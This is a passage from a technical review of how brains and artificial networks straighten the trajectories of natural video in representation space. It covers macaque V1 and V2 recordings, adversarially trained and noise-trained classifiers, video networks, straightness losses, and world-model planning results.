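Pooling helps to explain why a clip of a prairie straightens more than a clip of a smile, but it accounts for very little of the average effect. The model predicted a median straightening of 0.6 degrees for natural clips, when the measured value was 9.9. The correlation of 0.79 between predicted and measured curvatures covers natural clips and fades together, so part of it only reflects the difference between the two groups. The correlation was 0.63 among natural clips alone and 0.02 among fades. The model also barely predicted how individual neurons respond to natural frames, with a median correlation of 0.07. Hénaff and colleagues suspect that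 the missing straightening involves interactions between a neuron's receptive field and the surrounding image, which simple stripes and bars don't fully engage.

### From V1 to V2 to perception

After correction for bias, perception straightened natural clips by around 30 degrees, about three times as much as V1 did. For the fades, curvature changed by roughly 24 degrees in both. If the V1 recordings were too poor to show the full effect, we would expect a smaller change in V1 for the fades as well, so the difference for natural clips probably has a more specific cause.

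Anesthesia is one possible explanation, and the review *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* identifies it as a limitation of the monkey data. *Neural straightening of natural image sequences in macaque V1 and V2* (Bai, Hénaff and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from awake macaques that kept their eyes on a fixed point while viewing shuffled frames from 16 videos. The study compared four groups of 52 to 87 units in V1 with three groups of 84 to 114 units in V2, the next area in the visual pathway. Both areas straightened natural videos, V2 more than V1, and both made artificial fades more curved.

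Nguyen, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *The second visual area straightens natural video trajectories* that the median change in curvature in two awake macaques was −2.7 degrees in V1 and −10.5 degrees in V2. The awake animals showed even less straightening in V1 than anesthetized animals had, so anesthesia doesn't seem to have hidden a large effect there.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the gap came from where the images fell on the retina. The human observers had seen large images covering both the center and the edge of the visual field, while the V1 neurons responded only to the periphery. For six videos shown at different locations, the median change in human perception was −45.7 degrees at the center of gaze, −58.8 just outside it and −40.4 in the periphery. Location makes some difference, but even the smallest change is almost four times the change in V2.

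They conclude that straightening builds up over several stages. The step from V1 to V2 supports this, but a gap of about 30 degrees between V2 and perception remains unexplained. Later visual areas may account for the gap, but it could also come from the small samples of neurons or from comparing monkeys with humans. The most direct test would be to record from the areas after V2 using the same videos.

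Hearing may follow a similar pattern. Using their indirect measure, Xu and colleagues found that the median curvature for natural speech was 3.3 degrees lower in human prefrontal cortex than in auditory cortex. Slower responses in prefrontal cortex could produce this difference on their own, so it is weaker evidence than the result with shuffled frames.

### Does the brain use the straight path?

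The experiments provide good evidence that the visual system straightens natural sequences selectively. They provide much less evidence about prediction, because none of the tasks required it. The human observers compared still images, and the monkeys were either unconscious or looking at a fixed point. The 2019 team acknowledged this and called for experiments that measure how well people can predict a sequence's upcoming frames.

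The 2019 team also tested predictors that combine several past frames with fitted weights and can therefore follow a steady bend. With four past frames, the prediction error for natural clips was lower in perceptual space than in pixel space by 21% of the average step length. Straightening would thus help other prediction methods besides linear extrapolation, and the data don't show which of them, if any, the brain uses.

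Linear extrapolation starts to be useful when a path's curvature is below 60 degrees, and straightening in V1 may be too weak to bring paths below that level. The example clips from the two studies had curvatures of 99 and 83 degrees in pixel space, and a typical V1 reduction of 10 degrees would leave such paths well above 60. The perceptual reductions are large enough to bring many paths below 60 degrees, so if the brain extrapolates linearly, it probably does so after V1.

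V1 might support a different kind of prediction. *A polar prediction model for learning to represent visual transformations* (Fiquet and Simoncelli, 2023) treats a moving pattern as a sum of waves. Each wave can be described by a pair of filter outputs, as from two simple cells a quarter of a cycle apart, and the pair moves around a circle as the pattern slides. This path is curved, but it is easy to predict in polar coordinates because the amplitude stays constant and the phase advances by the same angle at every frame. The model learns such filter pairs from natural video and predicts the next frame by repeating the last phase advance. It outperformed the motion-compensation method used in video compression and was competitive with deep networks. Its computations can be rearranged into parts that resemble V1's simple and complex cells.

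The complex cells in the V1 model discard phase through pooling, and phase is needed to locate a pattern precisely. A population of pure complex cells might therefore follow a fairly straight path but lack the information needed to predict exactly where an edge will be in the next frame. Fiquet and Simoncelli's model keeps the phase and extrapolates it, so its raw filter outputs don't have to follow a straight path.

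Separate evidence suggests that the visual system is organized for prediction. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model of the mammalian dorsal visual pathway* describes a network trained to predict upcoming video frames. It developed a mix of simple and complex cells like that in V1 and V2, and its higher levels became sensitive to the overall motion of a pattern. The same architecture resembled the brain less when it was trained to reproduce the present frame instead. However, the training did not reward straightness, so the result is not evidence that the visual system predicts by straightening trajectories.

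Straight paths can also arise without prediction as a goal. *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks* (2023) reports them in networks trained to classify still pictures despite disturbances. Straightening in V1 could similarly be a by-product of making responses tolerant to small shifts, as complex cells do. Xu and colleagues mention that straight paths may also make moments easier to distinguish, because moments further apart in time are then further apart in the representation.

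The evidence linking straightening to robustness is even weaker. None of the experiments on people or monkeys added noise or adversarial changes to the frames and checked whether perception was more stable where the path was straighter. Even a positive result would not show that straightness causes stability, since the same pooling could produce both. Testing that would require changing the curvature while leaving everything else alone, which is hardly possible in a living brain but can be attempted in an artificial network.

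## Which image and video networks straighten natural videos

In an artificial network, unlike in a living brain, researchers can keep the architecture fixed and change only the training. Tahereh Toosi and Elias Issa did this with ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier, in *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks*. The network processes each frame without any memory of earlier ones, so any straightening must come from how it transforms still images, as in the V1 recordings with shuffled frames.

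### One architecture, ten kinds of training

Toosi and Issa compared ten trained versions of the network. Four had conventional training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One of these used the standard recipe, one left out the usual random alterations of the training images, one used many more alterations, and one learned without labels. Three others learned to classify photographs with random noise added, each at a different noise level. The last three had adversarial training, in which an algorithm searches for the small change to each image that most increases the network's error, and the network learns to classify the changed image correctly. The size of the change is limited either in total length (L2) or at each pixel (L∞).

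They measured curvature layer by layer on 11 short clips from the 2019 perception experiments. In the conventional networks, curvature dropped in the earliest layers, but the drop didn't last. In the networks trained with noise or attacks, the drop persisted into later layers and came close to the 30 degrees estimated for human perception. The last column of the table shows their results relative to pixel curvature, averaged across clips.

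| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under a weak attack | Average curvature change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.4% | 52.3% | +4° |
| Many image alterations | 75.3% | 53.1% | +5° |
| Without labels | 70.2% | 41.7% | +7° |
| No image alterations | 64.4% | 28.1% | +4° |
| Adversarial, L∞ limit 4 | 62.8% | 61.4% | −9° |
| Adversarial, L2 limit 3 | 58.5% | 57.8% | −16° |
| Adversarial, L∞ limit 8 | 48.3% | 47.0% | −12° |
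| Noise, low | 39.4% | 36.0% | −8° |
| Noise, medium | 23.8% | 22.2% | −14° |
| Noise, high | 10.6% | 10.2% | −20° |

Each of the six networks trained with noise or attacks traced straighter paths than the standard network on all 11 clips.

The choice of clip matters even more. The standard network straightened a clip of leaves by 59 degrees and bent a clip of a prairie by 50. Even the straightest network bent the prairie clip by 18 degrees. V1 does roughly the reverse. It straightened the prairie most and left a clip of a smile unchanged, while the six networks bent the prairie by 18 to 39 degrees and straightened the smile by 9 to 25. Two clips are a small sample, but "brain-like" seems to describe the networks' average straightening better than their pattern across clips.

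Toosi and Issa also used the networks' layers to predict the responses of V1 neurons. The networks trained with noise or attacks predicted them better than the others, and across all networks' layers, straighter layers tended to predict V1 better. Straightness was a better guide to V1 prediction than robustness was. The layers that predicted V1 best straightened the clips by about 10 degrees, similar to V1 in anesthetized monkeys. Training with the medium noise level gave the best match, so more straightening did not always mean a better model of V1. The networks trained with noise or attacks made worse predictions for later visual areas, which Toosi and Issa attribute partly to the networks' poorer object recognition.

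### Straight networks can be bad classifiers

The network trained with the most noise was the straightest of the ten on 10 of the 11 clips, but it was also the least accurate. It classified only 10.6% of ordinary photographs correctly. Under attack, its accuracy was 10.2%, compared with 52.3% for the standard network.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the noise-trained networks for two reasons. They were built for randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. Toosi and Issa skipped that step and tested them on clean photographs, which a network trained only on very noisy images may handle poorly. The attack in the table is also much weaker than those used in adversarial training. A stronger attack would probably reduce the standard network's accuracy far more than that of the others.

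Straightness goes together with constancy, measured here as the share of a network's accuracy that remains under attack (the third column divided by the second). The noisiest network keeps 96% of its accuracy and the standard one 69%. All six networks trained with noise or attacks keep between 91% and 99%, while the four conventional ones keep between 44% and 71%. But a network can be constant and wrong. The relation is also loose within the conventional group, where the network trained without image alterations keeps only 44% of its accuracy but has the same average curvature as the standard network. In this sample, curvature separates the two families of training methods but is a poor guide to how networks rank within each family.

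### Attack strength and steadier predictions

In a study presented in 2023 and posted as a preprint in October 2026, Harrington and colleagues surveyed many more architectures using 12 clips from the same perception experiments. They focused on the layer just before the class scores, which other programs most often reuse. Trajectories in that layer were less curved for every adversarially trained object-recognition network than for its conventional counterpart, and for most of these networks they were also straighter than in pixel space.

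In the survey, Harrington and colleagues also varied the strength of the attacks used in training. Stronger attacks gave straighter paths when the change to each pixel was limited. Training with a limit on the total length of the change gave the straightest paths of all, but attack strength made little difference there. They suggest that a wider range of strengths might reveal an effect.

They then attacked a small set of ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a method from AutoAttack, a standard toolbox for testing robustness. The networks that had straightened the clips more were also more accurate under attack. This is the study's most direct evidence that curvature tracks adversarial robustness, but the networks were trained against attacks of different strengths, and stronger training attacks could raise robustness and lower curvature separately. If so, measuring curvature would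 add little to what is already known from the training record. Networks that were more accurate on unaltered test images, however, tended to straighten the clips less.

Harrington and colleagues also ran two ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 networks, one standard and one adversarially trained, on VGGSound, a large video collection that neither was trained on. The adversarially trained network had lower curvature, and the probability it gave to the correct class varied less from frame to frame. They recommend curvature as a proxy for the stability of a network's predictions that takes little compute.

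Two networks are weak evidence for that. If a network gives the correct class a low probability in every frame, that probability has little room to vary. The adversarially trained network is the less accurate of the two on ImageNet, so some of its steadiness could come from a lack of confidence in the right answer. A more convincing test would compare videos within one network and check whether its predictions are steadier where the path is straighter, after correcting for the average probability.

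### Robust networks with curved paths

If robustness itself produced straight paths, other kinds of robust network should have them too. Most of those tested so far do not.

Harrington and colleagues tested three of the five networks that perform best on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs damaged by noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions. None of them straightened the clips, not even the one that had undergone a modified form of adversarial training.

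Networks modified to tolerate small image shifts also failed to make the clips straighter than they are in pixel space, and the shift-tolerant ResNet-50 was only slightly straighter than the standard version. This is surprising because objects in a video mostly shift a little from frame to frame, and the same tolerance in V1's complex cells seems to help V1 straighten videos. Either the tolerance is too weak in the networks, or later layers undo it.

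The most informative counterexample is a network whose front end imitates V1, which resists attacks better than a standard network even though it had no adversarial training. Toosi and Issa attached this front end to a ResNet-50 and found straightening in the front end but not after it. Harrington and colleagues tested a network of the same kind, and its paths also lost their straightness after the front end, even with the built-in noise switched off. They conclude that adversarial training, not robustness, leads to straight paths.

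Straightening doesn't require adversarial training, since networks trained with random noise straightened the clips just as much as adversarially trained ones did. In AlexNet, an older and smaller network, adversarial training did not bring curvature much below that of the pixels, perhaps because the network is too small to benefit from it. The evidence fits the claim that paths become straighter when a large recognition network has to learn, in all its layers, to give the same answer despite small changes to any of the pixels. Adding robustness through a fixed front end or through smoother handling of shifts doesn't have this effect.

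This holds only for recognition networks. Harrington and colleagues examined 12 segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of an image. The networks combined two architectures, two datasets and three training methods, one conventional and two adversarial. Adversarial training lowered their output curvature only slightly, and all 12 networks produced paths that were more curved than those of the pixels.

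### Why noise and attacks might straighten a path

One plausible explanation is that the training makes a network less sensitive to details of single frames. Some changes in a video, such as the movement of a car, continue in the same direction for a while. Others, such as a glint on water, belong to one frame and bend the path just as measurement noise does. A network that has learned to ignore small arbitrary changes in the pixels would probably suppress many of these single-frame changes. This would also explain why more noise in training gave straighter paths.

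The explanation does not easily account for the corruption-robust networks, which should also ignore such details. If it is right, straightening should also be strongest for clips whose frames differ least in pixel space, because the training noise would cover most of their variation. Toosi and Issa tested this by measuring the radius of the smallest sphere that contains all of a clip's frames. They found a small correlation in the expected direction for networks trained with noise, but no correlation or the opposite one for adversarially trained networks, so the two kinds of training may straighten paths for different reasons. A simple further check would be to blur the clips and measure their pixel curvature again. If blurring alone reduced it by 10 or 20 degrees, we would have little need for a deeper explanation.

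Toosi and Issa prefer an explanation based on invertibility, which means that a recognizable image can be recovered from its representation. Earlier work had shown that in adversarially trained networks, the straight line between the representations of a cat and a dog passes through points that correspond to plausible images. They reason that in such a network, the line between the representations of a clip's first and last frames should pass near those of the frames in between.

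To test this, they divided that line into equal steps, searched for an image whose representation matched each point, and compared the results with the real frames. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the standard network averaged 0.28 over the 11 clips, and the three noise-trained networks averaged between 0.42 and 0.45. The two networks trained against L∞ attacks reached 0.53 and 0.58. The standard network's images looked like a blurry fade from the first frame to the last.

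These reconstructions show that the straighter networks keep a good deal of information about the scene. However, the straightest network scored 0.45, less than the 0.53 of an adversarially trained network that had straightened the clips by only half as much. The score must therefore also depend on how easily a network can be inverted, separately from how straight its paths are. Invertibility doesn't guarantee straightness either, because raw pixels are perfectly invertible and their paths are curved. This kind of interpolation uses the last frame of the clip, which a predictor doesn't have, so it isn't the same as temporal prediction, although Toosi and Issa equate the two.

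Harrington and colleagues emphasize what each task demands. An object usually stays in view for many frames, so a classifier benefits from a representation that changes steadily. A segmentation network has to follow how every outline moves, so a straight output path would be wrong for most videos. This explains why classifiers and segmentation networks differ, but not why robust classifiers straighten and standard ones, which have the same task, don't. The task may allow straight paths without being enough to produce them.

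### Networks trained to predict the next frame

PredNet, a network inspired by predictive coding, is trained only to predict the next frame of driving videos. If straight paths are useful for prediction, we would expect PredNet to straighten videos, but Harrington and colleagues found that its hidden layers straightened them little. Curvature rose in the first block of layers and then fell back towards the level of the pixels. It was slightly lower on driving videos than on the clips from the perception experiments. The network's output was about as curved as its input, but this doesn't test straightening, because a perfect prediction has the same pixels as the video and therefore the same curvature.

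The team then trained versions of PredNet with a penalty for curvature in one hidden layer. The penalty reduced curvature in nearby layers, but the predictions got worse. The mean squared error rose 42%, from 0.00687 for the original network to 0.00976, though this was still lower than the 0.02122 from copying the previous frame. The result counts against the idea that straightness is generally good for prediction, although the team tested only one architecture and the rest of the network may not have been able to use the straightened layer.

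Predicting the next representation instead of the next pixels seems to have a different effect. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a model that does this, trained on a simulated task called Push-T. Its paths became straighter during training, although nothing in its objective rewarded this, and ended up straighter than those of PLDM, a similar model whose objective does reward smooth change. The paper calls this a form of "temporal collapse". The term fits because a model that predicts its own representations can make prediction easier by simplifying them. Its straight paths then show that its representations are easy to predict, but these may or may not contain everything that matters in the scene.

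### Mixing information across frames

Networks built for video can combine several frames, which gives them another way to straighten videos. In *Straightening of Natural Visual Sequences in Video DNNs*, Zonneveld, Mettes and Groen (2025) tested 19 such networks, all trained to classify human actions, on 1,102 three-second videos. The earlier studies used a dozen clips. Thirteen of the networks were convolutional, with each unit combining information from a small neighborhood, and six were transformers, which combine information through attention.

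Eight of the 13 convolutional networks straightened the videos in their late layers. Typically, curvature first rose above that of the pixels and fell below it only near the end of the network. No transformer straightened the videos at any of the depths tested. C2D and TSN, two convolutional networks that process each frame separately and then combine the results, didn't either. Training on action recognition is therefore not enough to produce straightening, and mixing information between neighboring frames appears to be important.

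Toosi and Issa had earlier found small but measurable straightening in two ResNets trained on video clips for action recognition. This straightening was less selective than in the networks trained with noise or attacks, because the two ResNets did not bend artificial fades much more than natural clips.

Zonneveld and colleagues also compared each path with versions of itself in random order, which amounts to testing whether it turns by less than 120 degrees on average. The convolutional networks' paths were straighter than the shuffled versions at every depth. TimeSformer, a transformer whose global attention lets each frame draw on all the others, produced paths no straighter than the shuffled ones. Transformers that restrict attention to nearby frames did produce straighter paths than shuffling, but they still didn't straighten the videos relative to pixels.

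Zonneveld and colleagues argue that global attention disrupts the order of the frames. A simpler explanation may be that the state for every frame includes roughly the same average of the whole video. That average cancels when we subtract one state from the next, leaving only the differences peculiar to each frame, and their path can be very jagged. An average over neighboring frames would not cancel completely, because it changes gradually along with the video. We could test this explanation by comparing how widely each network spreads its attention with how curved its paths are.

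Simple averaging could also explain why some networks straighten videos, since repeated smoothing lowers curvature even in random data. In 2026, Zonneveld and colleagues added untrained networks to the comparison and found that the straightening results from training. Smoothing built into the architecture therefore can't be the whole cause, but the networks may have learned to smooth. The researchers did not test whether the networks that straighten are more robust or predict better, so the link to reliability remains untested in these networks.

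A path that doesn't straighten can still be orderly. In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026) examined V-JEPA 2, a transformer that learns from video by predicting the representations of hidden regions. In its deeper layers, the states of a single clip formed smooth curves along which the camera's vertical position changed gradually. The curves were plotted in three principal components, which can make even a random walk look smooth, so the plot alone is weak evidence. But following a curve from one state of a clip to another through the intermediate states retrieved a more coherent sequence of frames than moving in a straight line did, so the curve evidently contained information that a straight line would miss.

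### Jagged paths with strong features

DINOv2, an image network trained without labels and widely used for general-purpose visual features, produces paths that are far from straight. In *Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured its average curvature at 103 degrees over the first 50 frames of natural videos from the DAVIS collection, compared with 75 degrees for their own network, CroBo. In a clip of a person walking right and then left, CroBo's path went smoothly out and back, while DINOv2's zigzagged.

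CroBo learns to compress a picture into a single list of numbers, then use that list to reconstruct a crop of the picture with 90% of the crop hidden. The list must therefore record which objects are present and where they are, so when an object moves, its recorded position should move too. This could plausibly make paths straighter, even though CroBo's training has no objective for straightness, doesn't compare frames, and involves neither noise nor attacks. Similarly, the path of the bright spot in three pixels becomes straight once we describe the spot by its position.

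Lee and colleagues also used the frozen networks to control simulated robots. A controller using CroBo's features opened a microwave in 65% of attempts, compared with 22% for DINOv2, and turned a knob in 66%, compared with 25%. On two other control tasks, the scores were much closer, at 96 to 88 and 70 to 67. The straighter paths may not explain CroBo's advantage, because the two networks also differ in training data and objective, and a record of where things are would help a robot whatever the shape of the path.

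The study also lacks a pixel baseline, so it can't show that CroBo straightens in the usual sense. At 75 degrees with equal steps, the error from linear extrapolation would still be about 22% larger than from predicting no change.

The same uncertainty about baselines affects *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026), which reports that image networks "straighten" physically plausible videos. It compares the networks' paths on these videos with their paths on matched videos in which something impossible happens, rather than with pixels. On the plausible videos, the path of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, turned by about 102 degrees on average. The V1-like layer of CORnet-S averaged 91 degrees, and VOneNet, which has the noisy V1 front end described above, averaged 116, close to the 120 degrees expected of unrelated points. The impossible versions were only about 1 to 7 degrees more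 curved in these three networks.

A network's features can preserve the order of events in a video even when they follow a highly curved path. Bagad and Zisserman (2025), in *Chirality in Action*, tested whether features can distinguish opposite actions, such as opening and closing a door, which contain similar pictures in a different order. They joined the DINOv2 features of 16 frames end to end and trained a linear classifier on the result. This method did about as well as much larger video networks, or better. Averaging the features across frames, which discards their order, did noticeably worse. A classifier that receives all the frames can therefore read how the scene changes from the jagged path, without any extrapolation. The drawback is that the joined features are 16 times as long as those of one frame.

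## Training networks to have straight trajectories

Researchers can test whether straight trajectories help a network by adding straightness to the training objective and seeing what else changes. This is more direct than comparing networks that are already trained, which cannot show whether straightness helps because networks that differ in curvature also differ in other ways. Researchers have trained networks for straightness mainly to make image recognition more robust and to help simulated robots plan.

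### A loss for straightness

Niu, Savin and Simoncelli (2024), in *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences*, trained image networks without labels on short sequences of pictures. Their main loss is the negative average cosine between successive steps. It is −1 for a perfectly straight path, 0 for a path that turns by 90 degrees at every state, and 1 for a path that reverses direction at every state. They added two terms from VICReg, an earlier method for learning without labels, to stop the network from minimizing the loss by counting frames or ignoring its input.

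- The *variance term* penalizes every output whose standard deviation across the training pictures is below 1. The penalty is 1 minus the standard deviation, averaged over all outputs, so a network with constant output gets a penalty of about 1.
- The *covariance term* penalizes outputs that vary together. It adds up the squared covariances of all pairs of different outputs and divides the sum by the number of outputs.

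A frame counter could satisfy the variance term because its outputs change over time, but the covariance term would penalize it because they all change together. If its 128 outputs each have a standard deviation of 1, every pair has a covariance of 1 or −1, and the covariance term is 127, compared with 0 for uncorrelated outputs. The complete loss adds both terms, weighted, to the straightness loss. The team chose the weights that gave the best recognition of clean images.

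Neither term requires the outputs to describe the scene. Information about the scene seems to come from the order of the frames, because the outputs revealed little about the pictures when the team shuffled the frames during training.

The team compared straightening with invariance, a more common objective that pulls the outputs for all frames of a sequence towards each other. They kept the same variance and covariance terms. An invariant network has to discard whatever changes during the sequence, such as an object's position, while a straightening network can keep it as long as it changes in a constant direction.

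### Why linear layers straighten and rectifiers bend

The first experiment used a seven-layer network and 20-frame sequences of handwritten digits that moved, rotated or changed size. The paths became straighter from layer to layer, especially near the last one, where the loss was applied. The convolutions and other linear operations straightened the paths, while the rectifiers, which set negative values to zero, usually bent them.

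A linear layer can straighten a path by shrinking the directions in which it turns. The path through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0) turns by 90 degrees. If a layer shrinks the second coordinate to a tenth, the turn falls to about 11 degrees. Shrinking the first coordinate instead would sharpen the turn, so training has to find the right directions to shrink. For the bright spot that crosses three pixels, a single linear output with weights 1, 2 and 3 gives the spot's position, which makes the path straight.

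A rectifier can bend a straight path, unlike a linear layer. For example, the path through (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2) is straight. A rectifier sets the negative value to zero, which moves the first point to (0, 0) and makes the path turn by 45 degrees. This can happen wherever one of a path's coordinates changes sign.

The network trained for straightness kept information that training for invariance removes. Niu and colleagues could read a digit's identity from both networks, but its location, size and orientation only from the straightened one. They also predicted a later state by extrapolating linearly from two earlier ones, and read these properties from the prediction. These readings were nearly as accurate as those from the actual state, and much more accurate than assuming no change. As one would expect, extrapolation failed when a digit bounced off an edge or switched from growing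 to shrinking.

### How parallel paths help classification

The network separated the digit classes even though the loss doesn't refer to them. Sequences of the same digit undergoing the same kind of change tended to move in similar directions, while sequences of different digits tended to move at right angles to each other.

This arrangement suits a linear classifier, which scores a picture by its position along an axis. If the paths of all moving 3s run in one direction and the classifier's axis is perpendicular to that direction, a 3 gets the same score wherever it is in the frame. The network can then represent location without affecting the classification. Niu and colleagues found that the classifier's axes were closer to perpendicular to the paths than random directions were, and closer than in the invariant network.

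In the network trained for straightness, the states of one digit under one kind of change also had a lower effective dimensionality than in the invariant network, while all the states together had a higher one. The researchers suspect that similar pictures pass through the same linear pieces of the network, so their paths straighten in similar directions. They think the variance and covariance terms spread different groups across the available space. If so, straightness alone doesn't produce the separation between groups.

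### Robustness tests

For the robustness tests, the team turned CIFAR-10 photographs into three-frame sequences. A crop window slid or zoomed at a constant rate while brightness, contrast, saturation and hue changed linearly. They trained a ResNet-18 on these clean sequences, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to its features. The straightened network was about as accurate on clean images as the invariant one, and it did better in most of the tests:

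- With random Gaussian noise added to the pixels, it was substantially more accurate over a wide range of noise levels.
- Under adversarial attacks with a limit on the total length of the change, it was more accurate at every attack size. Each attack took 500 steps, each a tenth as long as the limit, to make sure that the search for the worst change had converged.
- On 18 types of image corruption, all at the highest intensity, it was more accurate for many types, especially the various kinds of noise.

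The invariant network was better only on changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, and on fog, which mostly lowers contrast. Both networks were trained on such changes, but only the invariance objective trains a network to ignore them. The straightened network can represent a change in brightness as movement along a line, and an extreme change may move the state so far along that line that the classifier fails.

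The comparison is flawed because the straightened network had a second straightness loss after its first block, while the invariant network apparently had no early loss. The team added the second loss because they had found that it improved robustness further, so part of the difference may come from training the straightened network at two depths.

A stronger test added the straightness loss to four existing methods for learning without labels: Barlow Twins, SimCLR, W-MSE and DINO. Each modified version used the same data and settings as its original. None of the originals straightened the sequences. With the loss added, all four produced straighter trajectories and were more robust to attacks and noise. This is good evidence that training for straightness improves robustness, though the early loss was again part of the change. The result also complements the finding that adversarial training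 straightens trajectories.

Niu and colleagues suggest that their method achieves results similar to those of adversarial training with less computation. Their robustness comparisons include only networks trained without labels, so it is unclear how close the method comes to adversarial training.

The training data also limits the result. Each sequence has three frames, so its path can bend only once. Because every change proceeds at a constant rate, a straight path is always an appropriate target. In real videos, objects stop, turn and disappear behind each other. The team used synthetic sequences partly because the available object videos covered too few classes, 30 in one collection and 9 in another. They ran one test on real motion, using depth recordings of hand gestures, and the straightened network again tolerated noise better than the invariant one. But those recordings have no cluttered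 background, and the task was not object recognition.

### Straight paths for planning

A robot can plan with a *world model*, a network that predicts what its actions will do. An encoder turns the camera image into a state, and a predictor estimates the next state from the current state and an action. A planning program tries action sequences in the predictor and looks for one whose predicted final state is as close as possible to the goal image's state, usually in straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

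On a curved path, this distance can be a poor measure of the number of steps to the goal. If a path turns by 18 degrees at every step, in the same direction and plane, a state 10 steps from the goal is only 6.4 step lengths away. A state 20 steps from the goal coincides with it, because the path has closed into a loop. On a straight path with equal steps, the distance is proportional to the number of steps.

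In *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained world models with an added loss of 1 minus the cosine between successive steps. In a U-shaped maze, two places on either side of the inner wall look close together but are many steps apart. After straightening, the distances between states closely matched the lengths of the shortest routes through the maze, although the training data contained only inefficient routes. In another maze, touching the right wall teleported the agent to the left side. In one example, the straightened model used this shortcut, so its states seem to reflect how places are connected and not just how they look.

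Straightness may also make it easier to find a plan. Gradient descent improves a plan by repeatedly adjusting the actions in the direction that reduces the final distance fastest. It is slow when this distance depends strongly on some combinations of actions and hardly at all on others. The *condition number* measures this imbalance, and its ideal value is 1.

Wang and colleagues analyzed a simplified model in which the next state is A × state + B × action. If the matrix A is the identity, which leaves the state unchanged, each action simply adds its effect, and the first action counts as much as the last. Otherwise, A multiplies the effects of early actions again at every later step, stretching some and shrinking others. If ε measures how far A is from the identity, then for a plan of K steps

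condition number ≤ κ(B)² × ( (1 + ε) / (1 − ε) )^(2(K − 1))

where κ(B) is the condition number of B. With five steps, the factor after κ(B)² is about 5 when ε is 0.1 and about 140 when ε is 0.3. This is an upper limit, and it holds only for linear models. The step from straight paths to a small ε also requires actions that change smoothly, and it covers only the directions that the training paths visit.

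The table gives success rates for gradient planning with a frozen DINOv2 network and a small trainable layer on top. In the Wall task, the agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. In PushT, it pushes a T-shaped block into position.

| Task | One plan, without straightening | One plan, with | Replanning, without | Replanning, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 80% | 91% | 91% | 100% |
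| U-shaped maze | 44% | 94% | 81% | 100% |
| Medium maze | 72% | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| PushT | 70% | 77% | 79% | 85% |

A penalty on large steps and a loss that pulls neighboring frames together did not improve planning on PushT. This counts against the idea that any loss favoring slow change would have worked just as well.

Some of the gains may have another cause. Without straightening, training degraded so badly that the researchers cut the learning rate for these encoders to a tenth, so the two versions differ in learning rate as well as loss. The largest gain, from 7% to 100% on Wall with replanning and an encoder trained from scratch, mostly reflects the failure of the version without straightening. Straightening may therefore have helped partly by stabilizing training.

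Straightening also didn't always help. When the goal was 50 steps away instead of 25, the success rate of replanning with the layer on top of DINOv2 fell from 27% to 24% on PushT but rose from 72% to 88% in the medium maze. With a slower planner that samples many action sequences, success in the medium maze fell from 93% to 87%.

### When the straightest model plans worst

*Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares LeWorldModel with two new models on OGBench-Cube, in which a simulated robot arm moves a cube. One new model learned to infer the robot's action from two successive states. The other learned to infer both the action and measured physical quantities, such as positions and velocities.

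| Model | Average cosine between steps | Successful plans | Directions containing 95% of the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.69 | 74% | 17 |
| Infers actions | 0.62 | 85% | 30.2 |
| Infers actions and physical quantities | 0.55 | 87% | 32.8 |

The model with the straightest paths planned least successfully. LeWorldModel's paths mostly continued in the same direction, with occasional near-reversals. A path that moves back and forth along a single line can have a high average cosine. For example, if 85 of 100 turns have a cosine of 1 and the other 15 have a cosine of −1, the average is 0.70. A high score can therefore mean that the states move in few directions rather than that they track the scene well.

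*LeWorldModel* suggests why straightness might arise without being a training goal. Its anti-collapse term spreads out the states at each time step separately but does not constrain how they change over time, so the encoder can simplify their paths. The choice of this term also affects straightness, as *Sub-JEPA* (2026) applies a similar term within subspaces and reports even straighter paths on PushT and OGBench-Cube.

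The comparison by Liu and colleagues can't show that straightness hurts planning. The models they compared had different training objectives, one of them learned from physical measurements that LeWorldModel never received, and they measured straightness on only one task. They also took LeWorldModel's success rate from its original paper, although a later experiment found a similar rate of 77%.

### Increasing straightness in the same model

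That later experiment is from *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (Zhu, Li and Zhu, 2026). They trained LeWorldModel with different weights on the straightness loss and kept the rest of the setup the same, with three runs per weight. TwoRoom resembles the Wall task, and in Reacher a two-jointed arm has to reach a target position.

| Weight of the straightness loss | TwoRoom | OGBench-Cube | Reacher | PushT |
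|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 77% | 82% | 95% |
| 0.005 | 91% | 77% | 88% | 93% |
| 0.05 | 94% | 79% | 83% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 85% | 81% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 87% | 84% | 21% |

On OGBench-Cube, the strongest straightening raised LeWorldModel to 87%, matching the best model of Liu and colleagues. LeWorldModel's weaker planning there was therefore not caused by overly straight paths. Making its paths straighter helped, even though straightness was a poor guide for choosing between models.

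On PushT, the same change ruined planning. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how strongly the model's predictions depend on the actions. Straightening made the predictions for different action sequences more similar. This can help if it mainly removes differences that don't matter for the goal, but if the predictions become too similar, the planner can no longer tell good actions from bad ones. They tested part of this explanation by changing how strongly the predictions of trained models responded to actions. When they removed all but the linear part of the response, success fell in every case they tried.

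The explanation fits the results better than it predicts them. By one measure, the response to a single action fell by 83% on OGBench-Cube, where planning improved, but by only 52% on PushT at a weight of 0.1, where success had dropped to 55%. Zhu and colleagues argue that the response in the direction of the goal has to stay large enough, but they don't say how large.

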